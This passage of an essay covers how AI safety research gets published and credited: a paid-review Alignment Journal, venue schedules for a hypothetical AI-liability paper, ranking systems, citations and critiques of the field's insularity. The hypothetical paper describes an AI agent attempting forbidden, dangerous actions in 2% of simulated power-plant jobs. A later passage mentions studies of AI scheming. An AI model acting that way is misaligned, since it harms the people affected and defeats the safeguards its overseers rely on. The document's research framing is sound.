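The founders worry that paying reviewers will look to other academics like "another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". They also see a conflict of interest, since editors might pay their friends more. An editor's decision to call a review excellent is worth $500 on a 20-page paper. Editors in such a small field will often know the reviewers and authors. Scott Aaronson, one of the journal's advisers, co-wrote one of the three ODYSSEY papers that the founders used to illustrate reviewer abstracts. The full board hears appeals, and an adviser may act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors.

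Some of the best-qualified reviewers can't accept payment, including foreign students on certain visas and most people who work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The founders plan to let reviewers donate their fee to charity, but recognise that this is a much weaker incentive.

Because the journal is archival, authors can't get its reviewers' help and then publish the same paper somewhere better known. The founders expect this to deter some people, and hiring committees may not recognise the journal's name for years. Authors can reduce the risk by presenting a shorter version at a workshop or conference first, but they then have to extend it substantially for the journal, and restoring omitted proofs isn't enough.

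One reader of the Alignment Journal's plans wanted a filter for low-quality AI-written papers from the start, because the incentive to submit them will grow with the journal. The founders said they expect to reject such papers by hand at first and don't know how soon they will need automated tools. Another reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered funding in the hope of making their own kind of research more prestigious. One of the founders thought the risk of bias from company money outweighed its benefits, but was willing to consider personal donations from employees.

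The closest precedent is *Distill*, whose interactive articles exhausted its volunteer editors. The founders of the Alignment Journal have tried to avoid this. They have a head of operations and a software lead, don't plan to support interactive articles, and are willing to publish plain PDFs at first. But they pay reviewers and not editors, who have to find reviewers, judge their reports and settle disputes over reviewer abstracts.

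The physics journal *Quantum* has lasted about ten years with volunteer editors and modest publication fees, which it readily waives. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, which makes it more expensive to run. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000, and if reviewers are paid for rejected papers too, accepting fewer papers wouldn't reduce the total. The founders have funding for the first year and have promised to keep accepted papers online even if the journal closes.

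## Placing one paper: submission rules and a worked schedule

"Strict Liability for Catastrophic AI Harm" is a hypothetical paper by a lawyer and an engineer. They argue that AI developers should pay for any catastrophe their systems cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The paper needs tort law, an experiment and a forecast of damage, and few referees could judge more than one of these.

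The legal part builds on strict liability, which American courts already impose for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, even when nobody was careless. One mark of such an activity is that it stays dangerous even when people do it carefully. To show that this is true of AI agents, the engineer tests one on 1,000 simulated jobs at a power plant, with all the usual safeguards switched on. The agent attempts a forbidden and dangerous action in 20 of them (2%).

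The paper then estimates the expected damage. If companies run 10,000 such jobs a year, agents will make 200 dangerous attempts. If one attempt in ten million leads to a catastrophe costing $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and under negligence law careful developers would pay none of it. All these figures are assumptions, and the catastrophe rate of one in ten million is the weakest. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

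### What authors may combine

Machine learning conferences don't let authors submit the same paper to two venues at once. ICML's 2026 call rules out papers "submitted in parallel to other conferences or journals", and ICLR has the same rule for 2027. ICML hasn't posted its 2027 call, so the schedules below assume that its rules stay the same. FAccT also refuses papers under review elsewhere. AIES (2026) makes an exception for papers under review at a journal, provided the authors publish only an abstract in the AIES proceedings.

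Law reviews mostly expect simultaneous submissions. The Yale Law Journal's *Volume 136 Submission Guidelines* and the Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions* page both encourage, but don't require, authors to give the journal a head start of at least ten days. On the Northwestern University Law Review's exclusive track, authors can't send the article anywhere else until they have a decision, and they must accept an offer if they get one (*Exclusive Submissions*).

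ICML, ICLR and AIES all allow preprints, although ICML forbids authors to advertise a paper as an ICML submission during review. Neither ICML nor ICLR treats a workshop paper as already published if the workshop has no published proceedings. A paper may count as already published if the workshop puts its papers in a permanent series.

Publishing the full paper at a conference is riskier for anyone who wants to publish in a law review later. Stanford requires that an article "in whole or in part, must not have been published before". FAccT offers an abstract-only option partly to protect later publication in law reviews, but authors have to choose it when they submit and can't switch afterwards. Some legal conferences also restrict prior publication. The Conference on Empirical Legal Studies accepts only papers that the authors expect to still be unpublished when the conference meets (*Call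 for Papers*, 2026).

To turn a conference paper into a journal article, authors have to add something substantial. The Alignment Journal takes its rule from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. New theoretical results, an entirely new application or significant new analysis may be enough. Extra background and "minor variations or extensions of previous experiments" are not, and reviewers decide the cases in between. Repeating the power plant test on a newer model would add too little. A proof showing when strict liability makes developers more careful than negligence does might be enough.

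### Keeping the paper whole

Suppose the authors have a finished draft at the start of January 2027. They post it on SSRN, because arXiv would probably treat it as a position paper, and then shorten it for a workshop and for AIES.

| Step | Submission | First decision | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN preprint | 4 January 2027 (assumed) | No peer review | January 2027 (assumed) |
| ICLR workshop | 1 February 2027 (suggested deadline) | By 26 February; under 1 month | Online by 26 February; under 1 month |
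| AIES 2027 | 20 May 2027 (assumed) | 16 July (assumed); 2 months | Mid-October (assumed); 5 months |

The workshop dates come from ICLR's call to organisers. ICLR told organisers on 29 November whether it had accepted their proposals, and the workshops meet in San Francisco on 29 and 30 April. The plan assumes that one of them suits a paper on liability. In 2026, the non-archival ICLR workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* took papers of up to four or nine pages and listed the auditing of AI agents among its topics. If no ICLR workshop fits, the paper could go to an ICML workshop on 5 or 6 August. One of ICML's 2026 workshops, AI4GOOD, aimed to bring safety and policy researchers together.

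AIES hasn't announced its 2027 dates, but they have varied little from year to year. The submission deadline was 14 May in AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2024, 23 May in its *Call for Papers* for 2025, and 21 May in 2026. Decisions came on 15 or 16 July in all three years. The assumed publication date is based on the online feed for AIES's *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2025), which is dated 15 October. This plan takes a little over nine months from finished draft to archival paper.

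Workshop reviewers would probably check the experiment quickly. AIES might assign a computer scientist and a lawyer, who would both read the whole argument, so either could ask where the one-in-ten-million estimate came from. That is the best reason to keep the paper whole, although the estimate needs a reviewer who studies industrial accidents.

The paper would reach the AIES audience and anyone who finds the preprint. The main drawback is limited space. Ten AIES pages hold perhaps 8,000 words (assumed). The median article submitted to law reviews in 2025 had 21,656, according to Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026). The legal argument would shrink to three or four pages, and a tort scholar would find it thin.

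The authors can recover some of this by publishing only the abstract at AIES. They would hear from AIES in mid-July and could send a much longer version to law reviews when most reopen around 1 August. AIES has to come first because it refuses papers that a journal has already accepted.

If AIES rejects the paper, the authors could try the ACM's symposium on computer science and law. *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025) describes the symposium's scope and gives examples of papers that belong there. The authors could also try FAccT. It selected 325 papers in 2026, and 30 of them (9%) had law and policy as their main area (FAccT, 2026).

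### Splitting it in two

In the other plan, the engineer's test becomes a machine learning paper for ICML, and the lawyer's argument becomes a law review article that also contains the damage estimate and cites the test.

| Paper | Submission | First decision | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, at ICML | 22 January 2027 (abstract by 14 January) | 3 May; over 3 months | Early August (assumed); over 6 months |
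| Law article, Northwestern's exclusive track | By 5 January 2027 | By 30 January; under 1 month | Early 2028 (assumed); about 12 months |
| Law article, open season | 1 February 2027 (assumed) | About 20 February (assumed); under 1 month | Early 2028 (assumed); about 12 months |

The ICML dates are on ICML's website. The exclusive track would delay the authors very little, because Northwestern opened it on 1 December and will answer just before most other law reviews start reading. But they couldn't use an offer from Northwestern to bargain with a higher-ranked journal. If Northwestern rejects the paper, they can submit it everywhere else two days later.

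The open-season figures for 2027 are estimates based on 2025. Scholastica found that law reviews that year took an average of 19 days to accept an article and made about 80% of their offers within 25 days of submission. They rejected 14 articles for each one they accepted, counting journals of every rank.

Printing takes much longer. In November 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* warned that articles sent to top student-edited journals in February probably wouldn't appear before the end of the year. The piece was advertising a peer-reviewed competitor that had published its latest articles within three to five months, but the SMU Law Review also planned far ahead. In *Open for Submissions*, its editor, Fournet, invited articles in 2026 for issues spread throughout 2027.

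The split gives the experiment a much better check, because ICML's reviewers could ask whether the simulated plant was realistic and whether the agent had noticed it was in a test. ICML now publishes the anonymous reviews of every accepted paper, so a law professor could read their objections. It also no longer requires authors to attend if their paper is accepted, so the engineer would not have to travel to Rio de Janeiro.

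Student editors would check the law article's cases and citations. Northwestern University Law Review also sends articles that reach its full board to outside reviewers when there is time, and Stanford Law Review has a similar practice. Yale Law Journal asks for data and replication code, which would let an editor check the multiplication. Even with these checks, editors and reviewers might not question the one-in-ten-million figure.

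Law reviews would probably accept or reject the article in February, before ICML's decision in May, while the 2% was still an unreviewed number in a preprint. If ICML's reviewers then find a serious flaw, the authors should tell the law review. They could still correct the article during the remaining months of editing.

Safety researchers would read the ICML paper, and lawyers and officials would read the article, but few people would read both. Machine learning readers would see the 2% as one more failure rate, while lawyers would read it as a fact in a footnote and not see how much it depends on a simulation. The authors would lose the connection between the paper and the article, which is the most original part of their work.

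Splitting the paper is probably still better for these two authors if both want academic careers, because each gets a paper in a form their own field recognises. If neither needs an academic job, a single paper is less work and makes the point better.

A compromise is the Northwestern University Law Review's *Empirical Issue*, which would take the whole paper at full length. The journal sends promising submissions to empirically trained scholars for double-blind review, and everyone who reaches that stage gets comments. For the current issue, submissions were open from 1 April to 1 May 2026, final decisions were due by 9 August, and articles will appear in print in March 2027. Assuming the same calendar, the next round would run from April 2027 to March 2028. Submission is exclusive and offers are binding, as in the winter track. The reviewers are mostly legal scholars, so they would probably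 be better at judging the damage estimate than the behaviour of an AI agent.

### What can go wrong

The two halves of a split paper can overlap too much. ICML's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, announced a campaign against "thinly sliced contributions". Authors with related papers at ICML must cite and discuss each one in the others and attach anonymised copies, or the chairs may reject them all. This rule would apply if the lawyer sent a short version of the legal argument to ICML's position track. The law article isn't an ICML submission, so only the general ban on parallel submission applies to it. To avoid breaking that ban, the law article should cover the experiment in one paragraph, with a citation, and the ICML paper should do the same for liability.

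If ICML accepted the test on 3 May, the authors could not combine the plans by sending the whole paper to AIES that month. A large part of it would be results already accepted by an archival conference, so they would have to reduce the test to a citation there as well.

A technical claim can be published without any specialist having reviewed it. In this paper, readers may assume the $10 million figure is as reliable as the well-reviewed 2%. The authors should give the range of $10 million to $1 billion in the abstract, ask an expert on industrial accidents to read the estimate, and say in the acknowledgements what that person checked.

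Legal workshops can help with this before submission. The Junior Faculty Forum on Law and STEM's *Call for Papers* promises comments from at least one senior scholar on each paper. The deadline for its November 2026 meeting was 15 June. The Private Law Theory Discussion Group's *CFP* for 2027 offers comments from two private law scholars, who would be qualified to criticise the tort argument but not the experiment.

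The most common failure is missing the submission window. The California Law Review's *Submit Articles & Essays* page lists 28 February 2026 as the closing date and 1 August as the reopening date, so a draft finished on 1 March had to wait five months. The University of Chicago Law Review says on its *Submissions to The Law Review* page that it reviews submissions year-round. About 46% of the law reviews on Scholastica also never close, though Scholastica warns that some of these aren't reading submissions.

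An ICML rejection could delay the paper almost as long. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a website that lists AI safety events, gives 6 May as the 2026 NeurIPS deadline. If the 2027 deadline falls on the same date, the engineer would have three days to resubmit after ICML's decision. If the engineer misses that deadline, the next chance is ICLR in mid-September (assumed), four and a half months after the rejection.

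Submitting the whole paper to FAccT before AIES shortens the wait after a rejection. In 2026, FAccT's paper deadline was 13 January and it gave final decisions by 8 April. Assuming the same dates in 2027, authors rejected by FAccT would have six weeks before the AIES deadline, while those who tried AIES first and were rejected would have to wait six months to submit to FAccT.

### Which venue to try first

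| Main aim | First choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic post in law | Law review article, Northwestern's exclusive track by 5 January, then the open season in February | Open season in August 2027 (assumed) |
| Academic post in machine learning | Test paper at ICML, 22 January | ICLR, mid-September 2027 (assumed) |
| Academic post in philosophy | Philosophy journal, with an article on why careful developers should pay | A technology journal such as *Philosophy & Technology* |
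| Speed | SSRN preprint and an ICLR workshop, 1 February | ICML workshop in August, with a deadline in May (assumed) |
| Influence on policy | SSRN preprint now, followed by a law review article | A policy journal such as *Global Policy* |
| Expert criticism of the whole argument | AIES, 20 May (assumed) | Northwestern's empirical issue, April 2028 (assumed) |

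## Credit and citation

A paper can get many citations from other authors but little credit from employers and funders when they hire, promote or award grants, or the reverse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had thousands of citations by 2026 without ever appearing in a journal or at a conference, while an article in a good law review can help its author get tenure even if hardly anyone cites it.

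### What computer scientists count

The website CSRankings ranks computer science departments by how much their faculty publish at selective conferences. Its main audience is people choosing where to do a doctorate, but a department that wants to climb the ranking has a reason to hire people whose papers count toward it.

CSRankings appears to include neither AIES nor FAccT. According to its *FAQ*, the conferences listed for an area must be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact, so that nobody gains by aiming at an easier one. In 2025 NeurIPS had nearly 30 times as many submissions as AIES. CSRankings can also add a new area if at least 50 of the most research-intensive American universities have published at that area's top conferences in the past ten years. AIES and FAccT together accepted 456 papers in 2025 alone, so an area for AI and society might meet that requirement.

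An area of its own would help a lot, because CSRankings scores a department by adding 1 to its paper count in each of n areas, multiplying the results and taking the nth root. Suppose a department has 99 papers in machine learning and none in a second area. Its score over the two is √(100 × 1) = 10. A paper at an uncounted conference leaves the score at 10, another machine learning paper raises it to 10.05, and a first paper in the second area raises it to √(100 × 2), or about 14.1.

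Co-authors split the credit for each paper equally. If an engineer and a lawyer write a paper together, the engineer's department gets half the credit. The other half normally goes to nobody, because the database covers only faculty who can supervise computer science doctorates on their own. Splitting credit stops people from inflating their scores by adding authors, but adding a lawyer reduces the engineer's department's credit as much as adding someone from a rival department.

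Some well-known work on AI risk earns no credit under CSRankings' rules. The 2024 consensus paper in *Science* doesn't count because CSRankings takes its data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography that doesn't index general science journals. Even if DBLP did, each of the paper's 25 authors would get only 0.04 of a paper. CSRankings also excludes papers shorter than six pages, including many workshop papers.

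By contrast, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann published their paper at ICLR, which counts. A position paper at ICML probably counts too, since it appears in the same proceedings as the main track. An engineer who needs computer science credit for a cross-field paper therefore has good reason to try a position-paper track before AIES, even though AIES is more likely to find a reviewer who understands the law.

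Some departments also keep their own lists. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) lists 36 conferences and 23 journals for AI and machine learning, with a star next to the conferences that CSRankings uses. AIES and FAccT aren't on it. High standards can't fully explain their absence, because more than half of the 36 conferences have no star, including regional meetings such as the British Machine Vision Conference. Perhaps few people in the department had published at AIES or FAccT and nobody thought to add them. A candidate with a paper at either conference could probably persuade colleagues to make an exception, but wouldn't need to for an ICML paper.

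These lists affect most people who publish at AIES and FAccT. In *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse Compared to Traditional Computer Science Conferences?* (2021), Acuna and Liang studied 381 papers from the two conferences between 2018 and 2020, along with 14,179 from ten large computer science conferences. They assigned each author to the field that person had published in most often over the past decade. At AIES and FAccT, 46% of authors were in computer science and another 24% in AI. Neither law nor philosophy was among the ten most common fields.

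Acuna and Liang found that only a quarter of the AIES and FAccT authors had also published at the ten large conferences. The others may have had papers in other venues their departments valued, but many probably couldn't rely on a record at NeurIPS or ICML to make up for an AIES paper that didn't count.

### Grades for conferences

Outside the United States, a committee is more likely to ask about a conference's grade in ICORE, the successor to the CORE ranking. Computing associations from Australasia, Italy and Spain run ICORE. The top grade is A\*, for a field's flagship conferences, followed by A ("excellent"), B ("good to very good") and C. Each conference has a page in the ICORE database, with the evidence and decision from any review, so authors can check the current grade of AIES or FAccT before they submit.

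New conferences are at a disadvantage. ICORE may leave a conference unranked or label it "NEW" if it is less than five years old, and ICORE accepts ranking submissions only about every three years. AIES reached five years in 2023. IASEAI hasn't yet, so someone who publishes there now may come up for promotion before the conference has a grade.

Grades can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the papers. In its 2026 round, ICORE told 34 conferences they had to be reviewed. Six submitted nothing, and four of those dropped from A to B "based on limited data". Submitting evidence doesn't guarantee that a conference keeps its grade. Formal Methods Europe (2026), an association for people who use mathematics to check that software works, sent extensive documentation about its main symposium, but ICORE still cut the symposium from A to B.

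Researchers in that field have described the harm a downgrade can do. Srinivas (2026), in *Core Rankings 2026*, wrote that the grades play an important role in young researchers' careers, travel funding and grant applications. Gigante (2026), in *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community*, added that they can change how a community does its research. Both were responding to downgrades in their own area, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but they would have had little reason to complain if employers ignored the grades.

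AI risk researchers could face a similar problem at a larger scale. A small conference needs someone to prepare its case every few years, and when a community publishes in many places, fewer people have a stake in each one.

### One paper, three departments

Suppose an engineer, a philosopher and a lawyer write the negligence paper together and AIES accepts it. If they publish it in full, it is a proper publication by any bibliographic standard. The latest AIES proceedings have both an ISSN and an ISBN, the standard numbers for serials and books (AAAI, 2026). But the three would get very different amounts of credit for it.

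The engineer's department would treat a FAccT paper as a refereed paper. In its 2027 call, FAccT tells authors that computer scientists consider peer-reviewed proceedings like its own as rigorous as journals. That is true of the best conferences, but FAccT has an interest in counting itself among them, and a department that relies on a venue list may not include it.

In philosophy, conference papers are usually drafts, so a hiring committee could easily mistake an AIES paper on a CV for a talk. The committee would probably treat a preprint as work in progress, which can show that the author is active but doesn't replace an article in *Philosophical Studies*.

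American law schools are more open to unpublished work when hiring than when granting tenure. Job candidates circulate a draft and present it to the faculty, so a good draft on SSRN can help someone get a job. For tenure, the school will want articles in law reviews, and a ten-page conference paper looks slight next to an 80-page article.

| Author's department | Likely value of the full paper at AIES | A better route to credit |
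|---|---|---|
| Computer science | A refereed paper, worth less than one at ICML or ICLR | A position-paper track, or a separate paper on the experiment |
| Philosophy | Somewhere between a talk and an article | Only the abstract at AIES, then a journal article |
| Law | Evidence of technical knowledge, but little towards tenure | Only the abstract at AIES, then a law review article |

The authors also want different things from AIES. The engineer needs the full text in the proceedings, while the philosopher and the lawyer need it kept out so that they can publish it elsewhere. If AIES isn't on her department's list anyway, it makes sense for the engineer to give way, since she would lose less than the others.

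FAccT gives authors the same choice, but a paper finished in January 2027 would miss that year's conference, which had a deadline of 3 November 2026. The call also excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", so the negligence paper would have to focus on agents that companies already use.

### Interdisciplinary research in general

Nobody has measured how much credit AI risk researchers lose by writing across fields, but there are good studies of interdisciplinary researchers in other areas, including one on grants, one on journal rankings, and one on the number of papers people write.

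Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Their data included rejected proposals as well as funded ones, which is rare. They used the field codes that applicants had given each proposal to score how evenly it was spread over its fields and how far apart those fields were in the official classification. A project in law and computing would therefore score higher than one in two branches of computing.

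The higher a proposal's score, the less likely it was to be funded. This held after adjusting for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. However, the study couldn't measure the quality of the proposals, and ambitious combinations of fields may be harder to plan well.

The result should apply to a lecturer who asks a national research council to fund a study of AI liability. It is much weaker evidence about someone at an independent institute. Open Philanthropy and similar funders aim to support work on AI risk, and a proposal that mixes philosophy with machine learning may be exactly what they want. Their funding could offset the penalty, at least for people who don't need the prestige of a government grant.

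In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Ismael Rafols and colleagues (2012) studied a ranking closer to CSRankings, the Association of Business Schools' list, which graded journals from 1 to 4\*. Many British business schools judged their staff by this list. The study compared three British research units in innovation studies, a field that draws on economics, sociology and engineering, with three leading business schools.

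Rafols and colleagues found that the innovation units were more interdisciplinary than the business schools by every measure they tried. The business schools did better on the journal ranking because its top journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than those lower down. They didn't have the same advantage in citations, so the ranking made interdisciplinary research look worse than citations did.

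Six units in one country are a small sample, and citations have biases too. But the mechanism isn't specific to business schools. People in the mainstream of a discipline list its best venues, and work outside the mainstream has to go elsewhere. Of the three studies, this is the most relevant to a computer scientist with an AIES paper. It is less relevant to a lawyer, because general law reviews accept articles on almost any legal subject and rank as high as any journal in the field.

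The third study, *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), shows why a researcher might accept these drawbacks. Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko followed almost 900 scientists at American university research centres, who had together published about 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work crossed more distant disciplines published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations. Leahey and her co-authors thought the lower output might come from the difficulty of learning and working across fields, from trouble with reviewers, or from both.

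As a hypothetical example, a specialist might write ten papers with 20 citations each, while an interdisciplinary colleague writes eight with 28 each. The colleague has more citations, 224 to 200, but a department that counts papers will prefer the specialist.

All these scientists worked at research centres, many of which exist to bring disciplines together. A lawyer and an engineer who met online and share no office or grant might well lose more time. They can't count on the extra citations either, since the study was about science and legal scholars cite and publish differently. A drop in output is probably a safer expectation than a gain in citations.

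### Who cites AI risk papers

Posting a preprint can lead to citations. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's arXiv paper on Goodhart's law began as a forum post. A few years after it appeared on arXiv, Manheim reported that other authors had cited it 7 times in its first year and 50 more times since.

He had also helped bring two other papers from the forum to arXiv, one with Issa Rice on highly reliable AI designs and the other a report on modelling AI risk scenarios. About a year after they were posted, Google had indexed no citations of either. The same route, with one author in common, therefore led to 7 citations in the first year for one paper and apparently none for the other two.

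Evan Hubinger and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019, on arXiv and as a series of forum posts. It argues that training can produce a model with its own goals, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. It has hundreds of citations, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has thousands. Neither paper went through a journal or conference, so peer review can't explain the difference.

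Choosing one or two papers for each route therefore wouldn't tell an author much about where to publish. Each of these papers also has something peculiar about its count:

| Paper | Route | First public | What distorts a citation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | arXiv only | 2016 | Authors at leading AI laboratories, and more than ten years to collect citations |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | arXiv and a forum | 2019 | Some readers cite the forum posts instead |
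| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Forum, arXiv, then ICLR | 2022 | Many citations are older than the ICLR acceptance |
| *The Superintelligent Will* | Philosophy journal | 2012 | Bostrom repeated the argument in a bestselling book |
| *AI Rights for Human Safety* | SSRN, then a law review | 2024 | Printed only in June 2026 |
| Cotra's report on biological anchors | Shared document | 2020 | Authors cite a draft with no standard reference |

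Dividing by a paper's age doesn't fix this, because the number of people who might cite it has grown fast. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 101 safety papers in 2023, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. If 5% of safety papers cited a standard reference every year, it would get about five citations from the 2023 papers and 50 from the 2026 papers without becoming any more useful. This growth could explain part of the rise in citations of the Goodhart paper.

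Papers on technical topics also have an advantage because more researchers might cite them. A paper about how neural networks learn can be cited by thousands of machine learning researchers, whose own papers have long reference lists. Far fewer people who write papers are likely to read one on treaties, although its readers might include someone who is drafting a treaty.

Google Scholar finds preprints and journal articles reliably but indexes forum posts poorly, so a post can influence many papers and still seem to have no citations. CSRankings avoids citation counts partly because they change quickly, because Google Scholar often confuses authors with similar names, and because researchers can agree to cite each other.

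The venue may still make a difference. People who wanted more alignment research on arXiv argued that a machine learning author looks more credible citing a preprint than a forum post, and might leave the post out. They also thought that early citations attract readers, who then add citations of their own. Another forum user warned that if someone only posts an idea online, an academic may publish it later and get the credit. All three effects are plausible, and each would leave a forum post with fewer citations or less credit than the same text on arXiv.

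Some evidence also suggests that work from the cross-field conferences reaches other computer scientists. Acuna and Liang found that papers at the large conferences cited AIES and FAccT more over time, though the trend just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Their data don't support their other conclusion, that AIES and FAccT authors were relying less on the large conferences, because a trend at least as strong would turn up by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). The data for both findings end in 2020, before most of the growth in safety research.

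### A fairer comparison

For conferences, the best test would compare the citations of papers that were barely accepted with those of papers that were barely rejected. NeurIPS's experiments with two committees showed that luck decides many of these cases, so the two groups should be similar in quality. Someone could do this with ICLR's public submissions by comparing accepted and rejected papers that had the same average score.

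Most rejected authors submit somewhere else, so comparing borderline papers that ICLR accepted with those it rejected would measure the benefit of getting into ICLR over the usual alternative, not over staying unpublished. The comparison could work for interpretability or alignment training, but not for governance, because the big machine learning conferences accept so few governance papers, and hardly any of those would have been borderline.

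A funder could compare forums with arXiv by finding 100 good forum posts whose authors agree to take part, then paying editors to turn 50 of them, chosen at random, into arXiv papers. After three years, researchers would search the full text of new papers for the title and web address of each of the 100, because Google Scholar may miss some of them. They would separately count citations by people who had never written for the forum, since reaching those people is the main reason to publish outside it.

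A few papers would collect most of the citations, so averages would be misleading. A better comparison would be the share of each group with at least one citation from outside. If that share was 20% for the posts and 50% for the preprints, 50 in each group would be enough to show a clear difference. If the shares were 20% and 30%, a difference in samples of that size could easily be chance, and the funder would need several hundred posts.

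A third group of papers could go to both AIES and arXiv. The researchers would have to count every paper in that group, including the ones AIES rejected. Otherwise they would be comparing the best papers in one group with all the papers in another, and acceptance by AIES would seem to help even if it had no effect.

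## Academic legitimacy

A body of work has academic legitimacy when people outside its field are willing to treat it as research, even if they disagree with all of its conclusions. A field can lack legitimacy despite thousands of citations from its own members. Signs of it include critics answering the field's arguments, official bodies using its work in their assessments, and universities teaching the subject and hiring people to study it.

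AI risk research appears to have gained much of its academic standing recently. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the machine learning professor David Krueger recalls that most academics used to dismiss the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

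Critics also engage with the field's methods. Silva and Oduro, who argue that safety research ignores racism, classified tens of thousands of papers and found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The scale of their analysis suggests that they take safety research seriously as an academic field.

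### The charge of insularity

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how the field sustains itself. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that we should give great weight to people in the far future).

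According to Ahmed and colleagues, the community recruits through web forums and career advice, and produces knowledge through forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. These activities reinforce each other, since a student who finds the forum reads the papers posted there and may go on to work in the field. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the wider debate. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating the community's claims has to understand the culture behind them.

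The claims may still be true, but culture matters when outsiders can't check a claim and have to rely on how many experts agree. Suppose five researchers each have a 70% chance of being right. If they work independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the agreement will look more impressive.

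The evidence is qualitative. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes people posting research on forums without peer review and building on each other's work very quickly because they think the problem is urgent. She also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links with effective altruism. Some computer science professors took grants from cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund without asking about its aims.

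These observations don't show how common either practice was. A study of one community also can't show that the community's conclusions are less reliable than another's. Researchers in other parts of machine learning share funders and friends too, and many of them work for companies that sell AI.

Transformer reports that since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main funder) has given more than $205 million to groups working on very powerful AI. It also reports that some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. This is probably the clearest harm from insularity, since a referee from the older field might have spotted the earlier work.

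Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from 50 years ago on ape language. They warned that a close-knit group who expect dangerous behaviour may read too much into what they observe. They treat the work as research, since they take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on journals. Under its proposed code, researchers would have to document their work, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check and challenge the claims of even a very closed community, though the code wouldn't ensure that anyone did.

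The critics of AI safety had trouble publishing too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix that after a conference rejected one of her own papers, she asked around for papers about power in AI that hadn't found a publisher. The contributors then reviewed each other's work. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had objected to papers that named power as an issue or seemed too negative about the research community.

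AI risk authors used much the same route a decade earlier, when guest editors put together special issues for them. Both sides of this dispute report the same difficulty, which suggests that prejudice against AI risk isn't the whole explanation. Authors who criticise a field, or combine it with another, may have trouble with its referees whatever their views.

### Thorstad's case for peer review

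In *Epistemics Part 1*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower complaint about how effective altruists publish. He writes that much of their work is unvetted. He says that when an organisation does commission reviews, the reviewers often lack doctorates and share the authors' outlook, and they have no power to reject the work or demand changes. He adds that these publications often cite far less of the literature than academic papers do.

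Thorstad argues that because few readers can judge a specialised paper for themselves, experts need to check it before publication. Those experts should be independent of the author, anonymous so that they can be frank, and able to stop a bad paper. Forum comments don't reliably meet any of these conditions, because anyone can write one, usually under a name the author will see, and the post is already public. Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after negative reviews.

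He offers two kinds of evidence that peer review works. The first is a survey of researchers, in which 93% disagreed that peer review was unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. The second comes from studies that compare reviewers' judgments with later results. Li and Agha found that even among funded medical research projects, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna found that papers submitted to four top economics journals gained more citations when their referees had recommended them more strongly.

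These studies support the claim that expert reviewers can tell better work from worse. They don't compare refereed papers with forum posts, and the people in the survey had built their careers on peer review. Thorstad also says that most scholars think effective altruists' writing isn't worth reading. He bases this on what he thinks academics would say if asked, though Krueger's and Saphra's recollections also suggest it.

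Thorstad published all of this on a blog without peer review, as he acknowledges. He says a typical post takes him about four hours and a typical paper about four months. He advises readers who want to understand peer review to stop reading his blog and turn to the academic literature.

### Criticism after publication

Defenders of forums reply that open criticism can be tougher than any referee's report. Their best example is AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might advance over the following years, released online in 2025 without journal review. Readers praised it, and then a critic published a long attack on its forecasting models. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight recalls that people then said this was why peer review was needed.

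The blogger dynomight disagrees, arguing that authors who want to get into a journal write in arcane language, cite anyone who might review them and hide every flaw they can, and that writing this way takes ten times as long. AI 2027 was easy to read and its models were open to criticism, so a stranger could find the problems and everyone could see them.

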